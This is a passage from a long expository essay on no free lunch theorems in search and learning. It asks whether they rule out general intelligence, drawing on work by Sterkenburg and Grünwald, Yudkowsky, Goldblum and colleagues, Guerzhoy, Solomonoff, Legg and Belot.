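Sterkenburg and Grünwald present a theorem from a 2014 textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David. It concerns learners that sort inputs into two classes after training on at most half of the possible inputs. For every such learner, there is a task on which its expected error is at least 1/4, although another learner has an expected error of zero on the same task. The theorem doesn't average over tasks, and here the error also includes inputs from the training data.

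The 1/4 comes from averaging the learner's error over all possible labellings, with every input equally probable. At least half the inputs are still unseen after training, and the learner gets half of those wrong on average, so its average error is at least 1/4. An average can't be higher than every number that goes into it, so the learner's error must be 1/4 or more on at least one labelling. The proof uses the uniform average only to show that such a labelling exists, so the conclusion holds even if most labellings never occur in nature.

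But the conclusion is also weaker, because the successful rival may be a "learner" that ignores its data and always gives the right answers to that one task, which makes it useless for anything else. The conclusion doesn't imply that all learners are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by the philosopher Gordon Belot on predicting endless sequences. For every learner in that setting, another succeeds in all the same cases and some more, so some learners are strictly better than others but none is best.

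Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this weaker claim is the real lesson of the theorems. Any fixed procedure for getting from data to conclusions has an inductive bias that makes it fail at some tasks another procedure could learn. They add that many standard algorithms are not fixed procedures, because the user supplies a list of candidate rules along with the data and can change the list for the next task.

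### The exact condition for search

The search theorem can hold without a uniform average over every possible function. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that all search algorithms do equally well on a set of equally probable problems if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*. A set is closed under permutation if, for each problem in it, it also contains every problem made by shuffling that problem's values among the options.

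For example, suppose one of four boxes, A, B, C and D, contains a prize. This gives four possible problems. Shuffling can only turn one of these problems into another, so the set is closed and no order of opening the boxes is better than any other. If we add a fifth problem, in which A and B both contain prizes, the set is no longer closed, because the other five ways to place two prizes are missing. Someone who opens A first will now find a prize on the first try in two of the five problems, while someone who opens C first will do so in only one.

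*Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) explains why closure has this effect. Even if the searcher knows how many of the remaining options have each value, every arrangement of those values is equally likely.

This condition applies to search and does not carry over to prediction. If one of four boxes holds a prize, someone who opens A and finds it empty can predict that B is empty too and be right two times in three. She has learned something from opening A, but it doesn't help her decide which box to open next.

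Closed sets are extremely rare. Igel and Toussaint (2001), in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, counted them by sorting functions according to how many options have each value. Shuffling never changes this tally, and it can turn a function into any other with the same tally. A closed set must therefore contain either all the functions with a given tally or none of them. With n options and k values, the number of possible tallies is the binomial coefficient C(n + k − 1, n), so the number of non-empty closed sets is

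2^C(n + k − 1, n) − 1

out of 2^(k^n) − 1 non-empty sets altogether. If there are four boxes and each contains a prize or nothing, there are five tallies, from no prizes to four, and 31 of the 65,535 sets are closed. With eight boxes there are nine tallies, and 511 of the 2^256 − 1 sets are closed, or about 4 in every 10^75.

That figure proves less than it seems to, because nobody gets their problems by picking a set at random, and the closed sets could in principle be the ones that matter. Igel and Toussaint have a better argument, based on the fact that options in practical problems usually have neighbours. An oven at 180 degrees bakes much the same loaf as an oven at 181, and that change never turns the best possible loaf into the worst. Shuffling can put the best and worst results side by side, so a set of problems that excludes such jumps can't be closed. In their 2003 paper, Igel and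 Toussaint write that violating the closure condition does not give anyone a free lunch but does ensure the possibility of a "Free Appetizer", which still requires an algorithm that makes use of the smoothness.

The same paper extends the condition to problems with unequal probabilities. All search algorithms tie if and only if any two problems that are shuffled versions of each other are equally probable. For example, the theorem would still hold if each problem with one prize were ten times as probable as each problem with two.

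Researchers have to find out by experiment how much difference a broken condition makes, and they can check exhaustively only on tiny cases. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) reports differences in efficiency between groups of algorithms on restricted sets of functions, where the options were the 24 ways to order four items. Ten items have 3,628,800 orderings, so there are 2^3,628,800 functions that give each ordering a value of 0 or 1.

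### Known exceptions

The proof for learning treated every wrong guess as equally bad. Under other *loss functions*, or ways of scoring errors, some learners can do better than others on the uniform average. Suppose melons have sweetness ratings of 0, 1 or 2, and the penalty is the square of the error. If all three ratings are equally probable, the average penalty is 2/3 for a guess of 1 and 5/3 for a guess of 0 or 2. A learner that always guesses 1 therefore beats one that always guesses 0 on the uniform average, although neither has learned anything.

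Two algorithms with equal averages can also differ case by case. In the breakfast table, "same as yesterday" makes two fewer mistakes than "always tasty" on the history NNN. "Always tasty" never wins by two, but it wins by one on three histories and loses by one on only one, so the averages are equal. Wolpert and Macready call this a "head-to-head" distinction. Wolpert devoted a companion paper to such differences, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), and in 2020 he speculated that they might eventually justify using cross-validation rather than its opposite.

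Another exception is *co-evolution*, where candidates improve by competing with one another, as when a program learns a game by playing against copies of itself. Wolpert and Macready proved in 2005 that some co-evolutionary algorithms are better than others over all possible problems. Suppose, for example, that a coach has to choose one of two players, and her choice will be judged by that player's worst result against any opponent. She has seen the first player lose and knows nothing about the second. The first player's worst result is already a loss, so the second can't do worse and might do better. The search theorem doesn't apply because her score depends partly on matches she hasn't seen.

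The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) also lists free lunches in continuous spaces, where an input can be any real number. Mathematicians disagree more about how much this result matters than about whether it is true. In his university lecture *No Free Lunch* (2024), Toussaint reports an argument by Anne Auger and Olivier Teytaud that no legitimate probability distribution over functions on such a space makes every value independent of every other. He replies that the main point survives, because if knowing a function's value at one point gives no information about its values elsewhere, except very close by, then no algorithm can make an informed choice about where to look next.

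### What the theorems assume and what they leave open

The basic theorems depend on these assumptions:

- There are finitely many inputs or options, and finitely many possible values.
- The average is uniform, or has enough of the same symmetry. The textbook version is the exception, since its conclusion involves no average.
- In learning, only unseen inputs count, and every wrong guess is equally bad. In search, only different options count, and the score depends only on the values found.
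- Computing time is free. Wolpert and Macready excluded it from their measure, so an algorithm that took a century to choose each option would tie with one that took a second.
- The learner is a fixed procedure for turning data into guesses, with no further input from a user who knows something about the task.

Several claims that people might expect to follow from the theorems don't:

- *All algorithms are equally good in practice.* Wolpert explicitly denied claiming this in 1996. He thought some algorithms do better in the real world because its problems are not uniformly distributed.
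- *A learner can succeed at only a few tasks.* This is close to LeCun's reading of the theorems. But every one of the 128 breakfast rules is right more often than wrong on four of the eight histories, and the number of such histories grows rapidly with the number of days.
- *Success at the tasks people care about must cost something at other tasks they care about.* The losses have to fall somewhere among all the logically possible tasks, but they could all fall on tasks that nobody will ever meet.

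## Whether the theorems rule out general intelligence

Premise A2 is a proved theorem, so anyone who rejects the abstract argument has to reject A1 or A3. A1 brings people under the theorem by treating intelligence as a problem-solving algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the theorems cover only formal rules that fully specify which conclusion follows from which data, and that everyday and scientific reasoning may not follow such rules. But denying A1 could exempt only people, because an AI system is an algorithm by construction. It is more promising to reject A3, the premise that a general intelligence would have to do better than chance over all possible problems.

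### A world with nothing to learn

The uniform average describes a world in which the past does not help predict the future. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, an online explainer, compares this world to an answer key made by rolling a die for each question. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) give the example of a million 1s in a row. Someone who assumed that the uniform average described the real world would still think 0 and 1 equally likely to come next.

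Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that assuming a uniform distribution amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, so it is no surprise that all learners tie under that assumption. They cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's related point that, under a uniform distribution over endless sequences of 0s and 1s, the probability is 1 that no computer program could generate the sequence. Someone who held a uniform prior would therefore be certain that the world was irregular, even though the prior may look like an admission of ignorance.

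Wolpert replied in 1996 that algorithm A beats algorithm B on as many priors as B beats A, which makes the uniform distribution the average case rather than an unusual one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this raises the same problem for priors, since he now needs a reason to count them all equally. They also think his critics were wrong to try to prove that the world is regular and should have asked him to justify his own assumption.

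This exchange is about the old philosophical problem of whether anyone can justify trusting a learning method without first assuming something about the world. Whether general intelligence exists is a different question, because it requires only that the world have regularities, not that anyone prove this in advance. Anyone who took the uniform average as a description of our world would also have to give up Chollet's second argument, because octopuses, people and Go programs would then be no evidence about other minds.

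The textbook version of the theorem, which involves no average, doesn't support A3 either, because the task a learner fails on may never come up, as Goldblum and colleagues note.

### What else the argument would prove

Even if we accept A3, a person, an octopus, a worm and a tossed coin all do equally well on the uniform average, so by this standard none is more specialised than the others. In the breakfast example, all 128 prediction rules had the same tally of good and bad histories, so none was broader than any other.

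The no free lunch theorem gives no reason to favour specialised systems over general ones. Averaged over every possible way of assigning shapes to proteins, AlphaFold would predict the shapes of unfamiliar proteins no better than a random guess. It succeeds because real proteins follow patterns, and anyone who relies on those patterns has dropped the theorem's assumption that all assignments count equally. That leaves open whether different fields share patterns that a broader system could use.

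The theorem also doesn't exclude anything that people hope for or fear from AI. It is compatible, for example, with the hypothetical system in the online explainer, which prints brilliant scientific papers in every field every few minutes and whose members can think a thousand times faster and copy themselves at will. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, made the same point in February 2025, saying that AGI only has to perform well in our universe.

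LeCun and his co-authors can accept the supposedly absurd consequence that people aren't general, since they say so themselves. That helps them against critics who treat human generality as too obvious to deny, but it doesn't help with the comparisons. They also believe that people can learn far more than a worm can and that specialists will outperform generalists, and neither claim is true on the uniform average.

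They could say that they use the theorem only against unlimited generality and that their case for specialists depends on finite resources. This would be consistent, but none of the definitions of AGI discussed earlier requires unlimited generality, and the argument from finite resources would have to succeed without the theorem.

### Four ways to predict a coin

If the uniform average can't show that one system is more general than another, the comparison needs another basis. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky compares four ways of predicting the flips of a coin that may not be fair.

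- A fixed rule always gives heads a probability of 73%.
- Laplace's rule starts with no idea how biased the coin is. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). That is 1/2 before any flips, 5/6 after four heads, and about 67% after 150 heads and 75 tails.
- A person also notices the order of the flips. After HTTHTTHTTHTT, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 5/14, or 36%, while a person is almost sure that heads is next.
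- Solomonoff induction can learn any sequence that a program much shorter than the data could produce. The binary digits of pi are an example, although they look random to a person.

We can compare them by penalising each according to the probability it gave to what happened: 0 bits for 100%, 1 bit for 50%, 2 bits for 25%, and so on. The table shows the long-run average penalty per flip, assuming the person is patient and keeps count.

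| Coin | Fixed rule | Laplace's rule | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 73% of the time | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Heads 7% of the time | 1.79 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Repeats HTT | 1.41 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Fair | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fixed rule is a specialist. It has a small advantage with the first coin because it doesn't have to learn anything. Over 1,000 flips, Laplace's rule has a total penalty of about 840 bits, and fewer than 10 of those come from having to learn. With the second coin, the fixed rule does about 1,400 bits worse than Laplace's rule.

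The theorem allows this because Laplace's rule spreads its losses over many sequences, so each loss is small. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so a rule can make some sequences more probable only by making others less so. A rule that always assigns heads a 50% chance has a penalty of 1,000 bits on every sequence of 1,000 flips. Laplace's rule has a penalty of 10 bits if all 1,000 are heads, and at most 1,005 bits on any sequence. It can therefore do 990 bits better than the 50% rule, but never more than five bits worse. Yudkowsky concludes that the lunch may not be free, but it is "not all that expensive".

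His ordering, from the fixed rule up to Solomonoff induction, assumes a world where biased coins and repeating patterns turn up more often than they would by chance. It also leaves some pairs of rules unranked. For example, a rule that spotted only repeating patterns would beat Laplace's rule on some sequences and lose to it on others.

Yudkowsky also uses the coins to answer Chollet's example of a human brain in an octopus's body. The part of the brain that controls movement might be like the fixed rule, unable to learn to control any other body, or it might be like a version of Laplace's rule that starts with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. This second rule also starts by giving heads a 73% chance, but it can change. If the coin really lands heads 7% of the time, its estimate will be about 13% after 1,000 flips and below 8% after 10,000. Both rules are specialised in that they do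 better with some coins than with others, but only the fixed rule cannot adapt. Yudkowsky says it is an empirical question which rule the brain resembles.

### Whether real tasks have patterns in common

Laplace's rule is useful because many coins are biased in the same simple way. For a learner to be general in a richer world, very different tasks would need to share some structure, and the learner's inductive bias would need to suit that structure. Goldblum and colleagues tested both conditions, using Kolmogorov complexity to measure structure. Random data almost never have a short description, and fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

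Ordinary file compression shrank a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes, compared with 836.7 when its contents were shuffled first. It shrank a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 gigabytes, compared with 9.69 when shuffled. If every possible file of the reviews' original size were equally likely, the chance that one would compress as far as the reviews did would be less than 1 in 10^1,292,913,987.

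This concerned the inputs, but a learner has to predict the outputs, or *labels*. For these, the researchers used trained neural networks as compressors. A network gives each possible label a probability, and the better its predictions, the fewer extra bits someone needs to recover the true labels. The total size is those extra bits, a compressed copy of the network and about 2.5 kilobytes of program. Listing the labels directly takes about 3.3 bits per label with ten equally common classes. The total was smaller than a direct list for most of the tables of data the researchers tried and for two standard collections of small photographs. In the tables, they had made all classes equally common, so a network couldn't save space by always guessing the most common one.

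They also proved their own no free lunch theorem from the same idea. A classifier that predicts labels well can be used to compress them, and random labels are almost always incompressible. So with enough random labels, no classifier of limited size can do noticeably better than guessing.

#### Image networks on tables

The next experiment tested a learner on data that did not suit its bias. A convolutional network is built for images and looks for patterns among neighbouring pixels. The researchers gave a small one tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, with each column turned into a pixel. The network still learned to predict well, even though the order of the columns was meaningless and its main built-in assumption was therefore wrong.

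To explain this, they used a bound on how far a learner's error on new cases can exceed its error on its training data. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the difference is no more than

√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K is the length of the compressed network in bits and n is the number of training examples. Suppose a network compresses to 1,000 bits and has 100,000 examples. With 99% probability, its error on new cases is at most 6 percentage points higher than its training error. If it compresses only to 10,000 bits, the limit is 19 points. The bounds for the real networks came close to their actual errors, and the researchers conclude that a preference for simple solutions explains almost all of this success.

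The network trained on each table separately, so the result shows that one way of learning suits many fields, not that one trained system can handle them all at once. A method designed for tables might still do better than an image network, and a defender of specialisation needs to claim no more than that.

#### Language models and simple sequences

To test language models, the researchers built number sequences from small formulas containing addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position i in the sequence. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose. The largest version, with 175 billion adjustable numbers, assigned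 simple sequences a higher probability than a much smaller version did.

GPT-3 could have picked up this preference from human writing, so they also tested its predecessor, GPT-2, before any training, with its weights set at random. They had it generate a million ten-symbol strings using only two different symbols, and defined a string's complexity as the length of the shortest block that repeats to produce it. Simple strings were again far more common than complex ones. The untrained networks could even complete simple strings more accurately than chance, although their average accuracy over all 1,024 possible strings must be exactly 50%.

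With strings of 100 symbols, the average complexity was:

| Source of the strings | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, smallest size | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, middle size | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, largest size | 46.34 |

With 100,000 strings from each source, the difference between random strings and untrained networks is certainly real but only about 0.4 out of 98. Nearly all of the trained models' bias towards simple strings came from training. But an average can hide a strong effect on the simplest strings. If one string in 270 were a single repeated symbol and the rest were random, the average would fall by about this much, and a uniform source would almost never produce such a string. This measure of complexity detects only repetition, however, and a bias towards repetition is very different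 from one that suits science or conversation.

#### One learner for small and large problems

Goldblum and colleagues also questioned whether people have to choose a specialised model for each task. They calculated that a program could test 100 million models on 20,000 examples and pick the best, and with 99% probability that model's error rate on new cases would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate in the test. A program that could choose well among specialised models in this way would itself be a broad learner.

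In a practical test, they combined two image networks with opposite strengths. GoogLeNet was right 93.8% of the time on a small set of photographs with ten classes and 69.8% on the larger ImageNet collection, while ViT, a bigger network, scored 72.0% and 81.1% on the same two sets. A mixture that favoured GoogLeNet unless ViT was needed to fit the data scored 93.9% and 81.1%. On a set with 100 classes, the mixture scored 72.0%, below the 75.2% that GoogLeNet scored alone. The mixture contains both networks in full, so it shows that a system can gain breadth without losing accuracy, but not that it can do so without extra computing.

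### Later disputes about simplicity

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), by Goldblum's co-author Andrew Gordon Wilson, builds on these findings to propose that general-purpose learners should consider a very wide range of hypotheses but prefer those with low Kolmogorov complexity. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) reaches a compatible result without mentioning simplicity. It uses Rényi entropy to measure how spread out the data are. If a trillion inputs are possible but the data are only as varied as a thousand equally likely ones, the amount of training data a learner needs depends on a number much closer to a thousand than to a trillion. The original theorem no longer holds once we know the data are this concentrated, although the paper proves a weaker no free lunch theorem for uneven distributions.

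Philosophers have been less satisfied. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) that no known theorem shows that simpler individual models predict better. Which model counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it. The bound that Goldblum and colleagues used is tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible, which is an assumption about the world. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that real data and neural networks share a low-complexity structure, but ask what the complexity is relative to and why we should expect the match to continue. We can't infer from past success that it will continue without assuming that the future will resemble the past.

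Sterkenburg and colleagues also suggest that people may have put some of the simplicity in the data. Researchers decide what to measure, how to classify it and which collections to publish, and they rarely publish a dataset in which nobody could find a pattern. Goldblum and colleagues surveyed standard datasets, so their results don't come from a random sample of the problems an intelligent system might meet. They acknowledge that they can't be sure their observations hold for all datasets.

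There is evidence that the bias has limits. Sterkenburg and colleagues report a 2025 finding by Damien Teney and others that a common type of network has a simplicity bias close to ideal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, such as learning from tables. This doesn't contradict the image-network experiment, since a learner can do well at a task without the best bias for it. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes how a preference for simple patterns helps when new cases resemble the training data but can lead a network to rely on shortcuts that fail when conditions change. For example, a network might learn to recognise cows by the grass around them and then miss a cow on a beach.

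These are good reasons to doubt that a preference for simplicity is all a general learner needs, but they don't justify returning to the uniform average. Although the critics disagree with Goldblum about why real tasks are learnable and how much structure they share, they all assume that many are learnable.

### A proof that learning human-like AI would take too long

Another argument concerns time rather than the limits of data. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that machine learning cannot produce human-like AI in a feasible amount of time. They grant that human thought is a kind of computation, so they accept that such an AI is possible in principle.

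They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She has to find a program of limited length that behaves like a person. Her method needs only a reasonable chance of finding a program that picks behaviour a person might show somewhat more often than random choice would.

Van Rooij and colleagues compare her task with Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows unmanageably fast as the problem gets larger. Each example in Perfect-vs-Chance pairs a string of 0s and 1s with a single 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts the single digit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to say which. If Dr. Ingenia had a reliable method, we could give it these examples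 and test the program it produced. If that program beat chance, we would know that a perfect one exists. Her method would then solve the intractable problem, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that she can't have one. They infer that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the flaw lies in what Dr. Ingenia's method has to learn from. The comparison works only if the method succeeds on every set of examples that an efficient program could generate, but she needs one that succeeds on human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure. A person's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. Guerzhoy points out that the mathematics would be the same if we replaced human behaviour with the photographs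 in ImageNet. The proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to sort those photographs, although neural networks learned to do so in 2012. It would apply equally to telling bright pictures from dark ones.

A defender of the proof might reply that people can follow almost any procedure, including one designed to scramble information so thoroughly that nobody could work out the procedure from its results. Guerzhoy doubts that this repairs the proof. People have limited working memory, so they would need pen and paper to follow such a procedure, and the procedure may be easier to learn if the data include their written steps. The data might even include a computer program that carries out the same procedure.

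Guerzhoy's objection is convincing, and it closely resembles the objection to A3. Both arguments draw a conclusion about our world from mathematics that covers every possible world, or the worst one. Van Rooij and colleagues can reply to anyone who cites today's chatbots that the chatbots' performance can't keep improving as situations become more complex. No finite number of successes can refute a claim about how difficulty grows. But the claim needs a proof about human behaviour specifically, and they have not given one. Guerzhoy adds that he hasn't proved the opposite either, so it remains possible that we will never find a bias that makes the task feasible.

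### Every learner needs a bias

Despite all of this, Sterkenburg and Grünwald's conclusion from the theorems still holds that no fixed procedure can learn from data without an inductive bias. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that experience can't supply all of that bias. They treat each past problem as a single example in a larger learning problem, to which the original theorem applies again.

Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the point with a toy model of evolution. Each creature is born with a fixed table that gives one of 19 answers to each of 19 possible inputs. There is one input each day, and only the creatures whose answer equals the input survive. Suppose that every possible table is equally common at the start, and that the first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11. The survivors will all have those three answers right, but only one in 19 of them will survive a new input on the fourth day,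 the same fraction as if there had been no selection. In real chemistry, some arrangements of molecules form more readily than others, so Ebtekar and colleagues think evolution began with a bias towards things that simple mechanisms can compute.

A general intelligence would therefore have to start with assumptions about the world, and it would fail where they were false. This doesn't limit it to a few tasks, because one assumption can hold across many. Yudkowsky's example is that people can walk on the Moon, although our ancestors didn't evolve there, because we can still use past experience to predict what happens next. Human intelligence would stop working in a universe where we couldn't use one measurement of an electron's charge to predict anything about the next.

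## Whether one learning rule can serve all computable tasks

Laplace's rule can learn any biased coin because its inductive bias suits all of them. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a bias meant to suit every pattern that a computer program could produce. If it works, a learner still needs a bias, but not a different one for each field. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) calls Solomonoff induction a "witness to the possibility of general learning", because it assumes only that the environment has some kind of structure.

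### Mixing all the predictors

The method combines many predictors into one. Suppose a woman watching a coin considers two rules. The fair-coin rule always gives heads a 50% chance, and the alternating rule gives a 100% chance that the flips will go heads, tails, heads, tails. She gives the rules weights of 90% and 10%. Her forecast is the weighted average of theirs, so she gives heads a 55% chance on the first flip.

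After each flip, she multiplies each rule's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the first ten flips alternate, the fair-coin rule's weight halves ten times, from 0.9 to about 0.0009, while the alternating rule's weight stays at 0.1. After rescaling, the alternating rule has 99.1% of the weight, and she gives heads a 99.6% chance on the eleventh flip. If the coin had started with two heads, the alternating rule's weight would have dropped to zero and she would have followed the fair-coin rule from then on.

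Solomonoff induction does this with all computable predictors, meaning every forecasting rule a program could carry out. There are infinitely many, but they can all have positive weights that add up to no more than 1, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do. The usual choice halves the weight for each extra bit of program length, so a 1,000-bit program has a weight of 2^(−1000).

### Why the mixture never loses by much

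Forecasts can be penalised in bits, as in the earlier comparison of coin rules. A predictor's *regret* against a rival is its total penalty minus the rival's on the same data. On the ten alternating flips, the alternating rule has no penalty and the woman has a total of 3.31 bits, so her regret against the rule is 3.31 bits. It would have stayed below 3.33 bits however long the pattern went on.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof. Let M(x) be the probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence x, P(x) the probability that one of its predictors gives to x, and w that predictor's starting weight. M(x) is a weighted sum over all the predictors. None of its terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

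M(x) ≥ w × P(x)

A predictor's total penalty is minus the logarithm, to base 2, of the probability it gave to the whole sequence, because the probabilities of successive symbols multiply and their logarithms add. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) − log₂ w

The regret is therefore at most −log₂ w. A rival with a weight of 2^(−1000) can outperform the mixture by at most 1,000 bits in total, or a thousandth of a bit per symbol over a million symbols. If that rival always gives the correct symbol a probability of 1, the mixture can give it a probability of 50% or less at most 1,000 times, because each time adds at least one bit to the regret.

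This bound holds on every sequence, even one that no program could generate, because only the rivals have to be computable. It is also consistent with the no free lunch theorem because, as with Laplace's rule, small losses on a vast number of patternless sequences offset the large gains.

The guarantee is weakest against specialised predictors, whose programs can be long. If a predictor's program fills a megabyte, or about eight million bits, the bound allows a regret of eight bits per symbol over a million symbols, while guessing by coin toss gives a loss of only one bit per symbol. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly criticise the standard version of Solomonoff induction, because specialised methods often contain a lot of background information.

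### A free lunch from simplicity

The bound limits the number of serious mistakes but not when they happen. That is a problem for a learner that trains first and gets no corrections afterwards. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) studies this case, replacing the uniform average with Solomonoff's weighting, which favours functions with short descriptions.

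Suppose a learner has seen all but the last three labels in a long list of inputs, each labelled 0 or 1. On the uniform average, it gets half of the remaining labels wrong. Under the new weighting, it can do better by guessing 1 for the rest whenever every label so far is 1. The function that labels everything 1 has a short description, so it keeps a fixed share of the weight however long the list is. Seven other functions also fit the data, but each has a 0 somewhere in the last three places. Their descriptions must include where the exceptions are, so their weights shrink towards zero as the list grows. With any other training data, the learner can choose a guess that is wrong no more than half the time on average, so its overall error falls below one half.

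Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because the gain may be tiny. They prove a stronger result for a learner that picks the simplest function consistent with its training data. If the training examples are a small random sample of inputs that are easy to describe, the learner's error on the remaining inputs is at most about twice the function's complexity divided by the number of examples. For a function with a complexity of 5,000 bits and a million examples, this limit is about 1%.

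The sample has to be random, or at least varied. In one of their examples, the inputs are the numbers 0 to 15, and the label is 1 for 8 and above and 0 otherwise. A learner trained on 0 to 7 gets only examples labelled 0. The simplest explanation is that every label is 0, which is wrong for all eight remaining numbers.

The free lunch comes from the weighting, so it does not show that simple functions are common in our world. The compression experiments are better evidence for that.

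### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computer can run the full mixture, because no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved this limit on predictors in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to turn inductive reasoning into a formal logic.

To see how the proof works, suppose the woman who predicts whether her oatmeal will be tasty uses a computer program, and the cook has a copy. Each morning the cook runs it on all the earlier breakfasts and makes whichever result it gives a probability of 50% or less. The sequence of breakfasts is computable because a program could carry out the cook's whole procedure. The woman's program never gives more than a 50% chance to what happens, so its penalty is at least one bit every day. A rival program that copied the cook's procedure would have no penalty.

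The full mixture would learn the cook's procedure after a limited number of mistakes, so it can't be a computable predictor. It is difficult to list the programs to mix because some run for ever without giving a forecast, and no program can identify all of those in advance.

The mathematician Leonid Levin made Solomonoff's idea rigorous by including programs that may stop producing output. A computer can then approximate the probability that the mixture gives to any sequence, with estimates that only rise towards the true value. But a forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities, and Sterkenburg shows that estimates of these ratios can't all improve so steadily. They eventually converge, but nobody can be sure how close they are at any given time. Getting a forecast therefore means stopping the calculation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor,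 and it is possible to construct a computable sequence that defeats it.

Putnam's argument therefore rules out building a perfectly universal learner. It doesn't show that a computable learner must be narrow, because it shows only that each predictor fails on some task designed to defeat it. A poker player may face opponents who study her habits and exploit them, but the weather doesn't change in response to a forecaster's methods.

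### How complex a broad predictor must be

No program can learn every computable sequence. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, showed that no short program can learn even all the reasonably simple ones, however much data and computing time it has. He counted a predictor as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, whether or not anyone can tell when.

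The sequence that defeats a predictor is about as simple as the predictor, because a short program can generate it by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each prediction. A predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must therefore have a complexity of about n bits or more. If it were much simpler, the sequence that defeats it would be among those it was supposed to learn. Legg also showed that predictors close to this minimum exist.

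A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that is all 0s after some point, however complicated the beginning. Legg also proved that a single short program can learn every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute, once n is large enough. Any sequence that defeats this program must therefore be extremely slow to compute, since 2^n is about 10^90 when n is 300, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

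The program is useless in practice because it runs an enormous number of other programs before each guess. After 50 symbols, it would need up to about 5 × 10^30 steps to make the next guess. But it shows that computing time, not Legg's limit on simplicity, prevents one short rule from learning every sequence that the physical world could plausibly produce.

Legg also found that, beyond a complexity of roughly 1,000 bits, no proof can establish that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to that complexity. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for one and print the predictor it was about. The predictor would then have a short description, which contradicts the previous result. Legg concluded that people developing very general predictors will have to rely mainly on experiments.

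### Whether failures outnumber successes

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) compares how many endless sequences of 0s and 1s a predictor can learn with how many it can't. A predictor that names each next symbol outright learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Its guesses then match the rest of the sequence, so each finite opening leads to only one sequence that it predicts correctly from that point on. We can put all the finite openings in a numbered list, so we can also list the sequences it learns. No numbered list can contain every endless sequence of 0s and 1s, so the sequences it can't learn form a larger infinity than those it can. Every predictor also has an "evil twin", which always makes the opposite guess and learns none of the same sequences.

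If we consider only computable sequences, we could list both those a predictor learns and those it fails to learn, so the two sets no longer differ in size. Belot compares them in another way, using a game in which two players take turns adding as many symbols as they like to a sequence. One player wants the predictor to learn the sequence, and the other, the spoiler, wants it to fail. If the predictor has been right about the first 1,000 symbols, the spoiler can add 1,000 that it gets wrong, which brings its error rate to one half. By doing the same on every turn, the spoiler wins even if "learning" only requires the error rate to approach zero. Mathematicians call a set of sequences *meagre* if the spoiler can always keep the result out of it. The sequences the predictor learns form such a set, so Belot concludes that success is incomparably rarer than failure.

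But a set that is rare in this sense can still be highly probable. The sequences in which heads make up half of all flips in the long run are also meagre, because the spoiler can always add enough heads to upset the balance, yet a fair coin produces one of them with probability 1. Belot cites a theorem that every probability distribution over endless sequences gives some meagre set probability 1. A learner could therefore fail on almost every sequence in his sense and still succeed on every one it meets. He agrees that learning becomes manageable when we know enough about the source, for example that it is a coin with a fixed bias.

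### Which patterns count as simple

Solomonoff's weights, like those in Legg and Hutter's measure, depend on the choice of programming language. The learner described earlier has seen 4 go to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. In most languages, a program that returns its input is shorter than one that calculates x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11). But someone could design a language in which the longer formula is a single command and returning the input takes a page of code. Solomonoff induction would then give more weight to the prediction that 0 goes to 9.

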